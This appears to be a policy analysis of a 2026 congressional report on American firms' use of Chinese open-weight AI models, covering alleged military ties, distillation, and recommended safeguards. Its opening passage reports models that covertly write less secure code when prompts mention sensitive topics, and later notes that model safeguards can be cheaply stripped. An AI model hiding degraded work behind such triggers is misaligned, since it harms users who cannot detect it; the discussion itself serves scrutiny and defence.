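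The finding also covers hidden behaviour. The chairmen cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary test of coding ability would miss this because its prompts would not mention such topics. A tester who knows what to look for can compare the model's code for the same task with and without the sensitive words, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all.

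The developers may not have planted the behaviour deliberately. Censorship training could have accidentally taught the model to do worse work whenever certain subjects come up. Either way, the customer gets weaker code. This matters more for Anysphere, whose product writes software, than for Airbnb's support assistant. Anysphere's customers could not have known to test for it until they knew which model they were using.

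### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

Annex A, "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", is less than a page long. The chairmen wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a channel to Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

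The chairmen present the visits as fact and infer the channel from them. They do not say that Zhipu helps the bureau hack foreign networks, though many readers will conclude that it does. The visitors may have wanted help with hacking, but they may also have been buying office software, asking about security or looking for recruits. Agencies across US intelligence were using Anthropic's models by 2025, so their officers have presumably met its staff too, and a Chinese committee could describe those meetings in much the same words.

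The military's purchasing records are easier to check, because they are documents with dates and specifications:

| Date | What the Chinese military sought | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, adaptable for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models to develop software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
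| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A training range for cyber operations, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek |

The last notice is the report's best evidence that China's military wants AI for hacking, and it is more direct than anything the U.S.-China commission published. But it shows only what the military wanted to buy for training, and the chairmen identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

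The only notice that names Zhipu is for an office network, and the notice for a cyber range names DeepSeek. The report therefore describes possible visits by a cyber unit to Zhipu and a cyber project that uses DeepSeek's model, but no document connects the two. The notices also don't show that DeepSeek cooperated, because the military can download an open-weight model like anyone else. For the same reason, using some of the same model families does not make American companies more exposed to the PLA.

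Some evidence of Zhipu's state connections comes from outside the report. Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg story for the German site Dr. Web, wrote that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This makes a channel between Zhipu and the Chinese state somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show what passes through it.

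### The classified annex

IANS reported no source for the visits. Some of the evidence may be in the report's classified annex. The chairmen may have had a good reason to keep it secret, since information about who enters an office in Beijing often comes from agents, intercepted messages or phone-location data, and a government that reveals such a source can lose it. Readers without access to the annex have to take the chairmen's word for the visits.

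Classified pages can contain doubts about a claim as well as support for it. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the public version of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had dropped caveats from the classified version, so its readers got a more confident judgement than the analysts had written. Readers without access to the House committees' classified pages cannot tell whether those pages strengthen the claim about Zhipu, weaken it or concern something else.

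A committee can reduce this problem without exposing a source by marking each claim that rests on classified material, describing the kind of source in general terms, and asking a senior member of the other party to confirm that the public wording is fair. The phrase "moderate confidence" also helps somewhat. Intelligence analysts use it for information that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence.

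Lawmakers who can read the annex can reasonably give it weight when they vote, but everyone else should treat the Zhipu claim as a serious lead that has not been publicly proved.

### Build the American Alternative

The 12 recommendations come under five headings: "Build the American Alternative", "Know What Is Running", "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies".

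First, the chairmen wanted a national effort to develop American open-weight models. They asked President Trump to give the developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Congress was already considering a related bill, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described as a measure to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

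Most of the other recommendations are defensive. The chairmen wanted a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic government evaluation of Chinese models. They also proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. The House Select Committee on China had announced in October, in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered DeepSeek off the systems of federal civilian agencies.

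The report therefore combines a case for a race with a larger defensive programme. The sections on tracking models and strengthening defences take up about eight pages, and the American alternative about one. The race also differs from the one the commission described in 2024, because it is for the market in cheap models that companies can adapt, where China is ahead.

The cyber evidence supports the defensive part better, since labels, tests and shared warnings all address the dangers in the fifth finding. An American open-weight model would remove the worry about hidden Chinese training, but an equally capable one would be just as useful to hackers, who could presumably remove its safeguards as cheaply. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, from Nvidia and other companies that favour open models, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses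 control of them on release. The case for building an American model therefore has to rest mainly on commerce and supply.

The five questions give different answers for the report's two main cyber claims:

| Question | Zhipu's model makes hacking easier | Zhipu has a channel to a military cyber unit |
|---|---|---|
| What do the chairmen claim? | It builds exploits alone, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards | Several visits indicate a channel |
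| On what source? | NIST and an American competitor | Annex A, with no public source reported |
| What proof of the rival's intent? | None, and the danger doesn't depend on it | A purchase notice for a cyber range, naming another developer |
| What uncertainty? | Estimates of cost and refusal rates, but no odds of an attack | "Moderate confidence", but no likelihood |
| Does the recommendation follow? | Yes for testing and defence, weakly for an American open model | It supports more intelligence work and caution in federal buying, but not a race |

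The chairmen did not claim that China or the United States could gain lasting superiority in cyberspace, or that AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Much of their evidence suggests that a lead would not last. They described Chinese developers who copy American models and publish the results for everyone, including hackers.

### The DeepSeek report of April 2025

The select committee had made some of these arguments 19 months earlier in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on one company. Moolenaar released it with Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat at the time (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The report found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, manipulated its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, and appeared to run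 on advanced Nvidia chips.

The first recommendation was to expand and enforce export controls and deal with the risks of Chinese models. The second was to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI", according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. The second recommendation comes closer to arguing for a race than anything in the 2026 recommendations, since a strategic surprise could include a Chinese breakthrough. But CyberScoop described the advice as slowing Chinese companies down while preparing in case that failed. A government can prepare for a rival's breakthrough without trying to get there first.

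The evidence for distillation improved between the two reports. In 2025 it included, according to Taipei Times (2025), a written statement from OpenAI, which was both the alleged victim and a competitor. By 2026 the chairmen could cite three federal agencies. The argument that Chinese models send user data to China became weaker. DeepSeek's app and website send what users type to the company, but Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs on American servers, and the chairmen accepted that running it there substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

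### Replies from companies, China and the defenders of open models

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. Airbnb and DoorDash had told the committees where they run the models and how easily they could replace them, which amounts to a partial defence. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sided with the chairmen, telling Smalley that companies would always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

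China had rejected the main accusations before the report came out. Its foreign ministry called the distillation advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is fair, since the chairmen gave price as one of the main reasons for the models' popularity.

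Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, gave a more revealing response. In a September article, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Officials in both countries now cite the other side's models as a threat because of what the models can do. Chen's article helps show how fear of American models could start a race, though it doesn't show that China is racing.

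American companies had also defended open-weight models before the report. A letter published by Nvidia and also posted by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. Both companies profit when customers run such models, Nvidia from chips and Microsoft from cloud computing. Their argument applied to open-weight models from any country. According to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, most of Silicon Valley opposed proposals in Washington to ban or severely limit open models. The chairmen's proposed bans are narrower and would still let Airbnb use Qwen for customer support.

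The letter and the report differ on how much using Chinese models makes customers dependent on China. The companies are right that a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. The chairmen replied, in effect, that customers will want newer versions. They noted that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would hurt companies that had not kept up with alternatives, but it would also push them towards American suppliers, and DoorDash's estimates suggest that many could switch within months.
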